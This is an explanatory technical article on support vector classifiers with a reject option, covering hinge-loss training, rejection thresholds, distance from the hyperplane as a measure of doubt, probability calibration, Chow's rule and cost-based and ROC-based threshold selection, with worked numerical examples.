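# Rejection thresholds for support vector classifiers, and passing rejected cases to human specialists

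## Support vector classifiers and the option to withhold a prediction

A support vector classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts cases into two classes by placing a flat boundary between them. In its ordinary form, it assigns every case to one class or the other, including cases almost exactly on the boundary. A classifier with a reject option can also withhold a prediction and pass the case to another model or a human specialist. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement for applications where mistakes have serious consequences. The usual way to add the option is to set two thresholds on the classifier's output after training, one for each class.

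Whether withholding a prediction is worthwhile depends on how its consequences compare with those of an error. In medical diagnosis, it may mean one more test, and in a telephone dialogue system it may mean passing the caller to a customer representative. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri observe in *Learning with Rejection* that such consequences are often easier to accept than those of a wrong answer. Sousa and Cardoso (2010), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, use the example of credit scoring. A lender labels past borrowers only as good or bad, but many borrowers in the two groups have similar records, so any automatic rule that decides these cases will make many mistakes. The lender can have a person review those applications instead.

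### Hyperplane, score and margin

Each case reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, its features. For a loan applicant these might include income and the number of missed payments. The list forms a vector x, and the case's true class is its label y, which equals +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. Training starts from a set of cases with known labels and produces one weight for each feature, collected in a vector w, together with a single number b, the intercept. The score of a case is then

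f(x) = w·x + b

where w·x means that one multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. A positive score gives the positive class and a negative score the negative class. The points with a score of exactly zero form the hyperplane, which is a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and the equivalent flat surface when there are more.

Rocha Filho and colleagues give a small example with two features, each between 0 and 1, weights of −0.8 and 2, and an intercept of 0.05. A case with feature values 0.0526 and 0.3 has a score of about 0.61, so the classifier predicts the positive class. If the first feature rises to 1 and the second stays the same, the score falls to −0.15 and the prediction changes to negative. The second score is also much closer to zero, a difference that a classifier uses only if it has a reject option.

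Many hyperplanes may separate the same training cases, and a support vector classifier uses the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the hyperplane, so a convention sets the scale by giving the training cases nearest to the hyperplane scores of +1 and −1. The lines where the score is +1 or −1 run parallel to the hyperplane, one on each side. Their distance from it is the margin, which equals 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Since a shorter w means a wider margin, training finds the shortest w that still gives every positive training case a score of at least +1 and every negative one a score of at most −1.

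### Soft-margin training

If the classes overlap, no such w exists. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to this situation. One might want the hyperplane that makes the fewest training errors, but finding it is an NP-complete problem in general, which means that no efficient method for it is known. Cortes and Vapnik therefore penalised the total size of the violations and not their number. In the form that appears in scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, part of the documentation of a widely used programming library, training minimises

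½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

over all choices of w and b, with the sum running over the training cases. The left-hand term favours a wide margin. Each term in the sum is the hinge loss of one training case. A positive case with a score of 1.4 lies beyond the margin and has a loss of zero. With a score of 0.3 it is on the correct side of the hyperplane but inside the margin, and its loss is 0.7. With a score of −0.5 the prediction is wrong and the loss is 1.5. The loss keeps rising in a straight line the further the case lies on the wrong side.

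The constant C sets the price of these violations relative to the width of the margin. A large C pushes training towards classifying every training case correctly, and a small C tolerates more violations in return for a wider margin. scikit-learn sets C to 1 by default and recommends a lower value for noisy data. (Rocha Filho and colleagues print a minus sign before C. This is a misprint: with a minus sign, larger violations would make the total smaller, and the minimisation would have no solution.)

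The hyperplane depends only on the support vectors, which are the training cases that lie on the edge of the margin or violate it. Training without the other cases would produce the same hyperplane.

When a flat boundary fits the data poorly, a kernel function can supply a curved one. It computes the dot product that two cases would have after a transformation into a space with many more dimensions. Training can then find a hyperplane in that space without writing out the transformed vectors. Cortes and Vapnik estimate that these vectors might have a billion coordinates for a polynomial boundary of degree 4 or 5 on 200 features. Each case still receives a single score, and the thresholds described below apply in the same way.

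### The rejection region

The reject option puts a band around the hyperplane. Its two edges run parallel to the hyperplane, and the classifier makes no prediction for any case that falls between them. The upper threshold t+ and the lower threshold t− are the scores at the two edges, and the rule is:

- if f(x) > t+, predict the positive class;
- if f(x) < t−, predict the negative class;
- otherwise, reject.

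With thresholds of 0.3 and −0.3, the case above with a score of 0.61 keeps its positive prediction, while the one with a score of −0.15 receives none. The rejection region is the set of inputs whose scores fall between the two thresholds.

This region is easily confused with the margin because both are strips along the hyperplane. The edges of the margin always have scores of +1 and −1, and training determines their distance from the hyperplane. The rejection thresholds are chosen after training and can be any scores. On diabetes records, Rocha Filho and colleagues obtained thresholds of −1.16 and 0.83, so the region extended past the margin on the negative side and ended inside it on the positive side. On breast cancer data, their thresholds were −0.49 and 0.24, well inside the margin.

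Two quantities describe how a band performs. The rejection rate is the share of all cases that fall inside it, and the accepted-case error is the share of wrong predictions among the cases outside it. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) also use the term coverage for the share of cases that receive a prediction, which is one minus the rejection rate. They point out that a classifier that almost never predicts is as little use in practice as one that almost always predicts and is often wrong.

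Ten invented cases show how the two quantities move. Sorted by score, they are:

| Case | Score | True class | Sign of the score gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.3 | positive | positive |
| B | 1.6 | positive | positive |
| C | 0.9 | negative | positive (wrong) |
| D | 0.7 | positive | positive |
| E | 0.2 | negative | positive (wrong) |
| F | −0.1 | positive | negative (wrong) |
| G | −0.4 | negative | negative |
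| H | −0.8 | negative | negative |
| I | −1.4 | negative | negative |
| J | −2.0 | negative | negative |

Different thresholds then give these results:

| t− | t+ | Rejected | Rejection rate | Wrong among accepted | Accepted-case error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | E, F | 20% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| −0.75 | 0.75 | D, E, F, G | 40% | 1 of 6 | 16.7% |
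| −1 | 1 | C, D, E, F, G, H | 60% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| −0.3 | 1 | C, D, E, F | 40% | 0 of 6 | 0% |

The narrow band does well because both cases it rejects were errors. Widening it to 0.75 on each side raises the error rate among accepted cases, because the extra rejections, D and G, were correct predictions and the error at C remains. A band from −1 to 1 rejects C too, but it leaves six cases in ten for someone or something else to decide. The last row reaches the same accepted-case error rate with only four rejections. C was on the positive side, so the lower threshold did not need to move.

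The error rate rises from 12.5% to 16.7% only because rejected cases are left out of the denominator. As a share of all ten cases, wrong predictions fall from 30% to 10%, stay at 10%, and then drop to zero. This share cannot rise as the band widens, because widening the band only removes predictions. Rocha Filho and colleagues leave rejected cases out of the denominator, whereas Sousa and Cardoso minimise a loss averaged over all cases, so error rates from different papers may not be comparable.

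### Origins and standard designs

The reject option is much older than the support vector classifier. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters. Worn print and noise in the reading device corrupted the characters, and Chow treated recognition as a statistical decision problem. He assigned a weight to each consequence of the machine's decisions and minimised the expected total. He also considered fixing the rejection rate and minimising the error rate. The resulting design had one channel for each character and another for rejection. VisionBib's *General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography, lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out an optimal rejection rule and a general relation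 between the probabilities of error and rejection.

Later tests of character recognition kept this way of measuring performance. The US standards agency NIST plotted the error rate of competing systems against their rejection rate. A system could supply a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and the characters with the lowest confidence were rejected first, so one set of answers was enough to plot the whole curve. The absolute value of a support vector classifier's score can be used to rank characters in the same way, provided the two thresholds are equally far from zero.

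Sousa and Cardoso distinguish three ways to build a two-class classifier that can reject cases: train two separate classifiers, train one classifier that learns its rejection region along with its boundary, or train an ordinary classifier and add thresholds afterwards.

A system with two separate classifiers rejects a case when they disagree and otherwise predicts the class they agree on. The designer trains the first with a heavy penalty for missing positive cases, so that its negative predictions are trustworthy, and the second with a heavy penalty for false alarms, so that its positive predictions are trustworthy. For support vector classifiers, this means using a different value of C for each class, which scikit-learn supports. In a rejected case, the first classifier typically predicts positive and the second negative. The approach is simple, but the two boundaries can cross. Where the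 classifiers disagree beyond the crossing point, the first predicts negative and the second positive, although each was supposed to give that answer only on strong evidence.

When a single classifier is trained to reject, the rejected cases can influence where its boundary falls. However, this requires an algorithm written for the purpose, usually for only one family of classifiers.

Thresholds added after training need only the classifier's score, so they also work on a classifier that is already in use. The edges of the band are parallel and cannot cross. Hendrickx and colleagues call this a dependent rejector, because the decision to reject rests on the classifier's own output. They name two drawbacks. The classifier is trained without information about which cases the thresholds will later remove, so it still fits its boundary to cases on which it will never make a prediction. The quality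 of the rejections also depends heavily on the confidence measure, which for a support vector classifier is a case's distance from the hyperplane.

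## Distance from the hyperplane as a measure of doubt

Thresholds set after training reject the cases closest to the hyperplane first. A narrow rejection band removes many errors if the classifier tends to misclassify those cases, but otherwise it mostly removes correct predictions.

### Distance, score, margin and class probability

The distance of a case is the length of the shortest straight path from its feature vector x to the hyperplane:

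distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

This path runs along w, which is perpendicular to the hyperplane. Moving a case one unit in that direction changes its score by ‖w‖, so the case must move |f(x)|/‖w‖ units for its score to reach zero.

In the earlier example with w = (−0.8, 2) and b = 0.05, the case (0.0526, 0.3) had a score of 0.608. The length of w is √(0.64 + 4) = 2.154, so the case lies 0.608/2.154 = 0.282 from the hyperplane. The nearest point on the hyperplane is (0.157, 0.038), and if the features moved just past that point, the prediction would change to negative. The case (1, 0.3), which had a score of −0.15, is 0.070 from the hyperplane.

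Within one classifier, score and distance differ by a constant factor, so they rank the cases of each predicted class in the same order. A score threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a distance of 0.139. However, distance also depends on the units of the features. If the second feature is recorded in units a tenth of the size, a value of 0.3 becomes 3. Changing the feature's weight from 2 to 0.2 keeps every score the same, but the length of w falls to 0.825 and the same case now lies 0.737 from the hyperplane. For this reason, researchers usually bring all features to a common scale before training. With a kernel, distance is measured in the transformed space, so two cases that look equally close to the curved boundary in the original features may have different distances.

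The margin of this classifier is 1/2.154 = 0.464 for every case, so a case at a distance of 0.282 from the hyperplane lies inside it.

Class probability is the share of cases with given features that turn out to be positive, whereas the distance depends only on the features and the weights. A distance of 0.282 could therefore correspond to a class probability of 0.6 or 0.95. Kwok (1999) points out in *Moderating the Outputs of Support Vector Machine Classifiers* that this makes it hard to choose a meaningful rejection threshold for an ordinary support vector classifier.

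(Older papers on pattern recognition use the term "distance rejection" for refusing inputs that lie far from all the training data. That is novelty rejection, and it has nothing to do with the distance from a hyperplane.)

### The case for rejecting near inputs

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. A classifier's errors concentrate near its hyperplane.
2. The chance of error falls steadily as the distance grows.
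3. Rejecting the nearest cases therefore removes more errors per rejection than any other choice.

Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, assume that a classifier misclassifies cases close to its boundary with high probability. Rüping, in *A Simple Method For Estimating Conditional Probabilities For SVMs*, argues that a small change in the features can move a near case across the hyperplane and change its prediction, while a far case needs a large change. If the class probability varies smoothly with the features, the classifier should therefore misclassify near cases more often.

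This reasoning works well close to the hyperplane. If the hyperplane separates the region where positive cases are more common from the region where negative cases are more common, and the class probability varies smoothly, then that probability must be close to one half near the hyperplane, and nearly half the predictions there will be wrong. But smoothness does not imply that the chance of error keeps falling farther out.

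The steady fall in the chance of error with distance matters because rejection depends on how cases are ranked. If the nearer of any two cases is at least as likely to be misclassified, swapping a rejected case for an accepted one further away can never increase the expected number of errors removed. Rejecting the nearest cases first is then the best policy at every rejection rate. Franc and Prusa (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*. Whether a designer sets a penalty for each rejection or fixes the tolerable error on accepted cases and rejects as few as possible, an optimal rule for a given classifier rejects the inputs most likely to be misclassified. Any measure that puts inputs in the same order does equally well, so distance can be used if it ranks the cases correctly, without having to equal the chance of error.

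### What the hinge loss does to the ranking

Training does not aim at such an order. Consider all the cases that share one set of features, and let p be their class probability. If the classifier gives them a score s, a share p of them are positive and have a hinge loss of max(0, 1 − s), while the rest are negative and have a loss of max(0, 1 + s). The expected loss at this input is

L(s) = p · max(0, 1 − s) + (1 − p) · max(0, 1 + s)

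For scores between −1 and 1 this simplifies to

L(s) = 1 − (2p − 1)s

If p is above one half, the loss falls in a straight line as the score rises towards 1. Beyond 1 the positive cases no longer contribute anything, and the loss of the negative ones, (1 − p)(1 + s), goes on rising. The best score is therefore exactly +1. By the same reasoning it is −1 when p is below one half. (At p = ½ every score from −1 to 1 is equally good, and at p = 1 so is every score of at least 1.)

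| Score s | Expected loss, p = 0.55 | Expected loss, p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.10 | 1.98 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.03 |

Both columns reach their minimum at a score of 1, even though a positive prediction is wrong 45% of the time when p is 0.55 and 1% of the time when p is 0.99.

Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, show that with a large training set almost every case has a score close to +1 or −1, provided that the kernel is rich enough to approximate any continuous function and the preference for a wide margin fades slowly enough as data accumulate. The class probability then cannot be recovered from the score over any interval of probabilities. Distances from the hyperplane are nearly equal, and the small differences that remain need not follow the chance of error.

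The classifier stays compact because it depends only on the support vectors, but Bartlett and Tewari showed that this compactness conflicts with estimating probabilities. If the class probability can be recovered from the score throughout a range centred on one half, then in the limit every training case in that range becomes a support vector. With the squared hinge loss, for example, the best score is 2p − 1, where p is the class probability. This gives a score of 0.10 for a probability of 0.55 and 0.98 for a probability of 0.99, but every training case whose label is at all uncertain becomes a support vector. Grandvalet and colleagues describe the ordinary hinge loss as a loose approximation to a probability model, accurate only at a score of zero. They and others have designed losses that are accurate at the rejection thresholds instead.

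A linear classifier is not flexible enough to reach this limit, because its score must change at a constant rate along w. Distances therefore always differ, but they differ because the boundary is flat, and they keep growing whether or not the class probability moves further from one half.

An invented example with a single feature shows how badly distance from the hyperplane can measure doubt. Of 1,000 cases placed symmetrically around zero, 600 lie within 1 of zero, where 98% of the cases above zero are positive and 98% of those below it are negative. The other 400 lie between 2 and 3 from zero, and only 70% of their labels match their side. A linear support vector classifier puts its boundary at zero, and no other boundary would make fewer errors.

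| Distance from the boundary | Cases | Errors | Chance of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 2 to 3 | 400 | 120 | 30% |

Without rejection, the error rate is 13.2%. Rejecting the 400 cases nearest the hyperplane removes about 8 errors and raises the error rate among accepted cases to 20.7%. Rejecting the 400 farthest cases instead would lower it to 2%. Real data could look like this if extreme feature values came mostly from carelessly recorded cases whose labels were also unreliable.

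### Turning scores into probabilities

On the finite training sets used in practice, the scores do carry some information. Rüping's explanation is that training chooses one function for all cases at once, so it cannot set each score separately to +1 or −1. Among the training cases that add to the loss, those that more closely resemble the other members of their class get higher scores for that class. The loss does not rank the remaining cases, which are correctly classified beyond the margin.

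Rüping illustrates this with one feature, drawing negative cases from a normal distribution centred on 0 and positive cases from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A support vector classifier and kernel logistic regression, a related method that estimates class probabilities directly, both find the correct boundary at 1. With equally many cases in each class, the true probability of the positive class is 0.88 at a feature value of 2 and 0.98 at a value of 3, so the chance of error falls from 12% to 2%. The support vector classifier's score is essentially flat once it leaves the range from −1 to 1, so it hardly separates confident predictions from very confident ones.

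The standard way to convert scores into probabilities comes from Platt (1999), who left the classifier as it was and fitted an S-shaped curve to its scores. As Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, present it, the estimated class probability is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f(x) + B))

The constants A and B are the values that make the observed labels most likely. To keep the curve from becoming too steep, the fit uses targets slightly above 0 and slightly below 1. With 50 positive cases, for example, the target for a positive case is 51/52, or about 0.98. The curve is best fitted on held-out data, because training affects the classifier's scores on the training cases. Lin and colleagues found a mistake and numerical faults in Platt's published procedure. LIBSVM, a widely used program for training support vector classifiers, has included their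 corrected procedure since version 2.6.

With A = −2 and B = 0, for instance, a score of 0.608 becomes a positive-class probability of 0.77. A score of −0.15 becomes 0.43, so the negative prediction has a 57% chance of being right. A designer can then reject every case whose positive-class probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, which is easier to justify than a band of scores.

Rüping compared several such conversions on 11 datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves in turn as the test set. He measured error as the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the actual outcome, coded as 0 or 1. For linear classifiers, Platt's method averaged 0.091 and kernel logistic regression 0.100. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a common choice for curved boundaries, they averaged 0.077 and 0.075. Support vector scores can evidently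 yield probability estimates about as good as those from kernel logistic regression, which is designed to estimate probabilities.

Rüping's own method was deliberately crude. It assigned one probability to all cases with scores above 1, another to all cases with scores below −1, and in the main version interpolated linearly between them. For linear classifiers its error was 0.093, barely worse than Platt's. This fits the idea that most of the score's usable information lies inside the margin, although the average error of the probabilities does not directly test how well the score ranks cases.

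None of this corrects a wrong order, because the curve rises with the score everywhere as long as A is negative. Each pair of probability thresholds therefore corresponds to a pair of score thresholds. With the constants above, rejecting class probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 means rejecting scores between −0.69 and 0.69. In the example with noisy labels far from the boundary, the far cases would still receive more extreme probabilities than the near ones. Counting how often each class occurs in separate score ranges could expose the reversal, since the counts need not rise with the score. However, this binning method was less accurate in Rüping's tests, with an error of 0.120 for linear classifiers when it used ten bins. It also gives every case in a bin the same probability, which discards any useful order within the bin.

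Kwok's conversion can change the order because it averages the class probability over the many weight vectors that fit the training data almost as well as the one training selects. Where these vectors give widely different scores, the average moves towards 0.5. Two cases with the same score can therefore have different probabilities, and confidence drops in regions with little training data. In an artificial problem with 500 training cases, the averaged output became less certain far from the data, while the other outputs Kwok examined, apart from the raw score, showed high confidence in most of the input space, including those regions.

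The effect was smaller on a collection of Reuters news stories, with 9,603 documents for training and 3,299 for testing. For most topics, the alternative weights agreed so closely that averaging made no difference, and one summary measure of accuracy was 72.0% with or without averaging. The method also applies the same relation between score and label everywhere, so it cannot represent labels that are clean in one region and noisy in another.

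### Measures that have outperformed distance

In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener measure doubt by training a classifier twice. They train it once and note its prediction for a new case, then train it again under the condition that this case must receive the opposite label. If the error on the training data is much larger the second time, the opposite label is hard to reconcile with the data, so they keep the first prediction. If the increase is small, they reject the case.

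The idea has a theoretical basis. With enough data, the best classifier of the chosen type very likely has a training error close to the minimum. If all the classifiers that close to the minimum agree on a case, their prediction matches the best classifier's. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) proves that, with high probability, a rule of this kind matches the best classifier on every case it accepts. But the rule's tolerance, which sets how far above the minimum a classifier's training error can be, is far too wide for small samples. For 100 training cases and eight features, the formula gives a tolerance of more than 3. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the rule would reject everything. The paper's experiments therefore use the increase in error only to rank cases.

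Minimising the number of training errors is intractable, so they approximated it using a support vector classifier with a C of 100,000. To force a label, they added the new case to the training set with ten times the weight of the other cases combined. Since the result varied a good deal with the sample, they repeated the procedure on 11 random resamples of the training data and took the median. They used distance from the boundary to break ties.

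The tests used six medical datasets, with 100 training cases and 200 test cases drawn at random in each of 500 repetitions (29 test cases for the small hepatitis dataset). With linear classifiers, the new measure gave a lower accepted-case error than distance on five datasets, and the two were indistinguishable on the hepatitis data. On the Pima diabetes data, rejecting more cases by distance never brought the accepted-case error below 8%, while rejecting more by the new measure lowered it steadily to zero. Wiener and El-Yaniv later repeated the comparison with an RBF kernel and found an advantage for the new measure on all six datasets.

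The Pima result is direct evidence that the chance of error does not fall steadily with distance from the hyperplane, because some of the farthest cases were wrong. The small training sets probably contributed, since the position of the hyperplane is uncertain with only 100 cases. The forced-label measure is designed to detect this uncertainty. It would not help in the one-feature example above, because forcing the opposite label on a far case would misclassify all the clean cases between it and the boundary. The measure would therefore still rank far cases as the safest. It also needs 2,200 additional training runs to test 200 cases with 11 resamples, whereas distance takes one multiplication per feature.

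Franc and Prusa learn the ranking from examples of the classifier's mistakes. After training a classifier, they apply it to a second set of labelled cases and train a separate function to give high values to the cases it gets wrong. For each error, they count the cases that the function ranks as equally or more doubtful, including the error itself, and the loss is the sum of these counts. Among four cases with different values, an error ranked least doubtful adds 4 to the loss, and an error ranked most doubtful adds 1. They proved that the function with the lowest expected loss orders inputs by their true chance of error. In practice they minimise a smoother version of this loss, for which they did not prove the same result.

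Rejecting 10% of cases by the learned function gave a lower error on the accepted cases than rejecting 10% by the raw score of linear support vector classifiers on all ten datasets tested. The datasets had 6,435 to 581,012 cases, and three of them had two classes. On IJCNN, a two-class dataset with 22 features, the error was 7.6% without rejection, 3.7% after rejecting the 10% of cases nearest to the hyperplane, and 0.4% after rejecting the 10% that the learned function ranked as most doubtful.

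These figures also show how well distance can work. Per 100 cases, the classifier makes 7.6 errors, and about 3.3 remain after rejection by distance. The ten rejected cases contained roughly 4.3 errors, close to the five expected if the classes were evenly mixed there. By the same calculation, the ten cases rejected by the learned function contained about 7.2 errors. With two classes, it is better to reverse predictions that are wrong 72% of the time than to withhold them, and doing so here would have cut the overall error to about 3% with no rejections. Much of the gain on this dataset must therefore come from the learned function finding where a flat boundary is in the wrong place.

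Unlike the classifier, that function had the advantage of additional labelled data, and its best versions also used products of features or a neural network. The version with only the original features still beat the raw score in most cases, but it was never the best. The experiments don't show how a richer classifier trained on all the labels would have compared. They do show that for a fixed linear classifier, which many users already have, a function learned from enough labelled data often ranks cases better than distance does. In the one-feature example, such a function could learn from the errors to reject the far cases first.

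### The gap to a perfect ranking

A perfect ranking for rejection would put every wrong prediction before every correct one. If a classifier is right on a share a of cases, rejecting the first 1 − a of the ranking would remove every error. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure how far accuracy on accepted cases falls below this ideal at each rejection rate.

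The ten invented cases in the earlier table included three errors, C, E and F. A perfect ranking would reject those three, leaving no errors among the accepted cases at a rejection rate of 30%. At the same rate, ranking by distance would reject F, E and G, leaving C as the one error among seven accepted predictions, an error rate of 14.3%.

Part of this gap usually cannot be closed. Rabanser and Papernot attribute it to five sources: labels that the features do not fully determine, a model too simple for the data, cases ranked in the wrong order, the limited size of the test sample, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data after training. The one-feature example separates two of these. At a rejection rate of 13.2%, a perfect ranking would leave no errors. Rejecting only far cases, which is the best that any measure based on the feature could do, would leave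 an error rate of 10.6%, and rejecting the nearest cases leaves 14.9%. Ranking by distance therefore accounts for 4.3 percentage points of the gap, and noisy labels account for the other 10.6.

Rabanser and Papernot tested neural networks rather than support vector classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Rescaling the networks' confidence made the stated probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged, much as Platt's curve preserves the order of scores. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most, because averaging can change how cases are ranked.

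They also relate the error in the ranking to a test of whether a second model, given the same inputs, can predict the first model's mistakes better than the first model's confidence does. If it can, the ranking can be improved. For a support vector classifier, a rougher check is to sort held-out cases into bands by distance from the hyperplane, separately for each predicted class, and measure the error rate in each band. If the error rate levels off or rises in the outer bands, widening the rejection region will remove mostly correct predictions and leave the distant errors in place.

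## Why each class gets its own threshold

Ranking cases by doubt gives the order in which to reject them, but not where to stop. The stopping point depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the stopping point differs between the two sides of the hyperplane.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that every error carries a penalty of 1, every rejection carries a penalty of r, and correct predictions carry none. If a case has probability p of being positive, a positive prediction is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected penalty is 1 − p. The expected penalty for a negative prediction is p. Rejection therefore has the lowest expected penalty when both p and 1 − p exceed r, which happens when the more likely class has a probability below 1 − r. This is Chow's rule, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) still presents as the optimal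 decision under a fixed penalty for withholding a prediction.

With a rejection cost of 0.3, the rule rejects every case whose class probability lies between 30% and 70%. With a rejection cost of 0.5 or more, it rejects nothing, because the more likely of the two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5, so choosing it has an expected cost of at most 0.5.

The band is symmetric around 50% only because both kinds of error are treated as equally harmful. In many applications one kind is worse. For example, a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm.

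### Separate costs for each class

Grandvalet and colleagues use four costs, all greater than zero:

| Decision | Case is positive | Case is negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict positive | 0 | c− (false positive) |
| Reject | r+ | r− |
| Predict negative | c+ (false negative) | 0 |

The expected cost is (1 − p)c− for a positive prediction, p·c+ for a negative one and p·r+ + (1 − p)r− for a rejection. The upper threshold on the class probability is the value of p at which a positive prediction and a rejection cost the same, and the lower threshold is the value at which a negative prediction and a rejection do:

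p+ = (c− − r−) / (c− − r− + r+)

p− = r− / (c+ − r+ + r−)

If both errors cost 1 and both rejections cost r, these become 1 − r and r, as in Chow's rule.

Rejection is only ever worthwhile if p− is smaller than p+. Grandvalet and colleagues write this condition as c−·r+ + c+·r− < c−·c+, and dividing by the right-hand side makes it easier to read:

r+/c+ + r−/c− < 1

Each fraction compares the cost of rejecting a case with the cost of misclassifying it, and the two fractions must add up to less than 1. If they are equal, each must be below one half, which is the limit in Chow's rule.

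Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative costs 5, and a rejection costs 0.3 for either class. A rejection then costs 0.3 times as much as a false positive and 0.06 times as much as a false negative. These fractions add up to less than 1, so rejecting some cases can lower the expected cost. The upper threshold on the probability that a case is positive is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3) = 70%, and the lower one is 0.3/(5 − 0.3 + 0.3) = 6%.

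| Class probability | Cost of predicting positive | Cost of predicting negative | Cost of rejecting | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.30 | negative |
| 12% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.30 | reject |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.30 | reject |
| 80% | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.30 | positive |

Chow's rule with the same rejection cost would have predicted the negative class for a case with a 12% probability of being positive. Here, the expected cost of that prediction is twice the cost of rejecting the case.

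When the cost of a rejection is the same for both classes, the formulas simplify to p+ = 1 − r/c− and p− = r/c+, so each threshold depends on only one kind of error. Doubling the cost of a false negative to 10 would lower p− to 3% and leave p+ at 70%. The upper threshold would not change because it separates positive predictions from rejections, and neither can produce a false negative.

The cost of a rejection can also depend on the true class. If a sick patient gets worse while waiting for a second opinion, r+ might be 1 while r− stays at 0.3. The upper threshold then falls to 41%, and the lower one rises slightly, to 7%. Patients whose probability of being sick is between 41% and 70% now receive a positive prediction, because the expected cost of a false alarm is lower than that of a delay.

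### From probabilities to scores

These thresholds apply to class probabilities, whereas a support vector classifier produces scores. With the loss that Grandvalet and colleagues designed, the score approximates log(p/(1 − p)) near the two thresholds. On that scale, 70% corresponds to a score of 0.85 and 6% to a score of −2.75. An ordinary support vector classifier needs a conversion such as Platt's curve, which one can solve for the score:

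t = −(log(p/(1 − p)) + B) / A

With the constants used earlier, A = −2 and B = 0, the thresholds are t+ = 0.42 and t− = −1.38. The classifier now rejects even a case with a score of −1, which has a 12% probability of being positive.

The lower threshold lies outside the margin, where the scores of a support vector classifier carry the least information about class probability. Positive cases are also scarce there. Only about six are expected among 100 held-out cases near the 6% threshold, too few to check the fitted curve closely. Setting the threshold low to avoid serious false negatives therefore places it where the conversion from scores to probabilities is least reliable.

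### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if the class probabilities are exact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that a separate threshold for each class can partly compensate for bad estimates, even when all errors are equally serious.

With a rejection cost of 0.3, a classifier should reject cases whose true probability of being positive is between 30% and 70%. If its estimates of that probability are ten percentage points too high in this range, it should reject cases with estimates between 40% and 80%. Chow's rule cannot produce this band because its single threshold always gives a band centered on 50%, such as 30% to 70% or 20% to 80%. With a separate threshold for each class, the classifier can predict the positive class only when its estimate for that class is at least 80%, and the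 negative class only when its estimate for that class is at least 60%.

With two classes, this repair works for any distortion that keeps the cases in the right order, because only the two cut-off points matter.

Fumera and colleagues proved that for every rejection rate, some set of class-specific thresholds is at least as accurate as a single threshold. This is unsurprising, since setting all the thresholds to the same value gives Chow's rule. How much accuracy the extra thresholds add has to be measured by experiment. They tested the idea on aerial and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with 5,124 pixels for training and 5,820 for testing. A nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network assigned each pixel to one of five kinds of land, such as sugar beet or bare soil. Class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy on the accepted pixels than a single threshold at every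 rejection rate up to 20%. However, Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to compare the rules, which favours a rule with five adjustable thresholds over a rule with one.

### Thresholds from the ROC curve

When only two thresholds are needed, they can be chosen directly from the scores, without estimating probabilities. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, does this with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. These rates are the shares of positive and negative cases, respectively, that score above the threshold. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is too high for any case to exceed it, and rises to (1, 1) as the threshold falls. Its shape depends on the order of the scores, not their values.

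Imagine lowering the upper threshold little by little from a very high value. Each positive case it passes changes from a rejection into a correct prediction, which saves r+. Each negative case changes from a rejection into a false positive, which adds c− − r−. With P positive and N negative cases in the data, lowering the threshold further pays as long as the curve is steeper than

(c− − r−)/r+ · N/P

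Lowering the lower threshold turns negative predictions into rejections. Each positive case then saves c+ − r+ and each negative case adds r−, so this pays as long as the curve is steeper than

r−/(c+ − r+) · N/P

Neither calculation involves the other threshold, so one can find the two separately. Tortorella used a single rejection cost for both classes. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) extended the method to a different rejection cost for each class and derived the slopes in this form.

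On the plot, combinations of true and false positive rates with equal total cost lie on a straight line of the given slope. The best threshold is at the point where the highest such line touches the curve. A curve drawn from a limited number of cases rises in steps, so Tortorella uses its convex hull, the tightest outline without dents that lies on or above the curve. The highest line touches the hull at a corner, or along an edge whose two corners are equally good.

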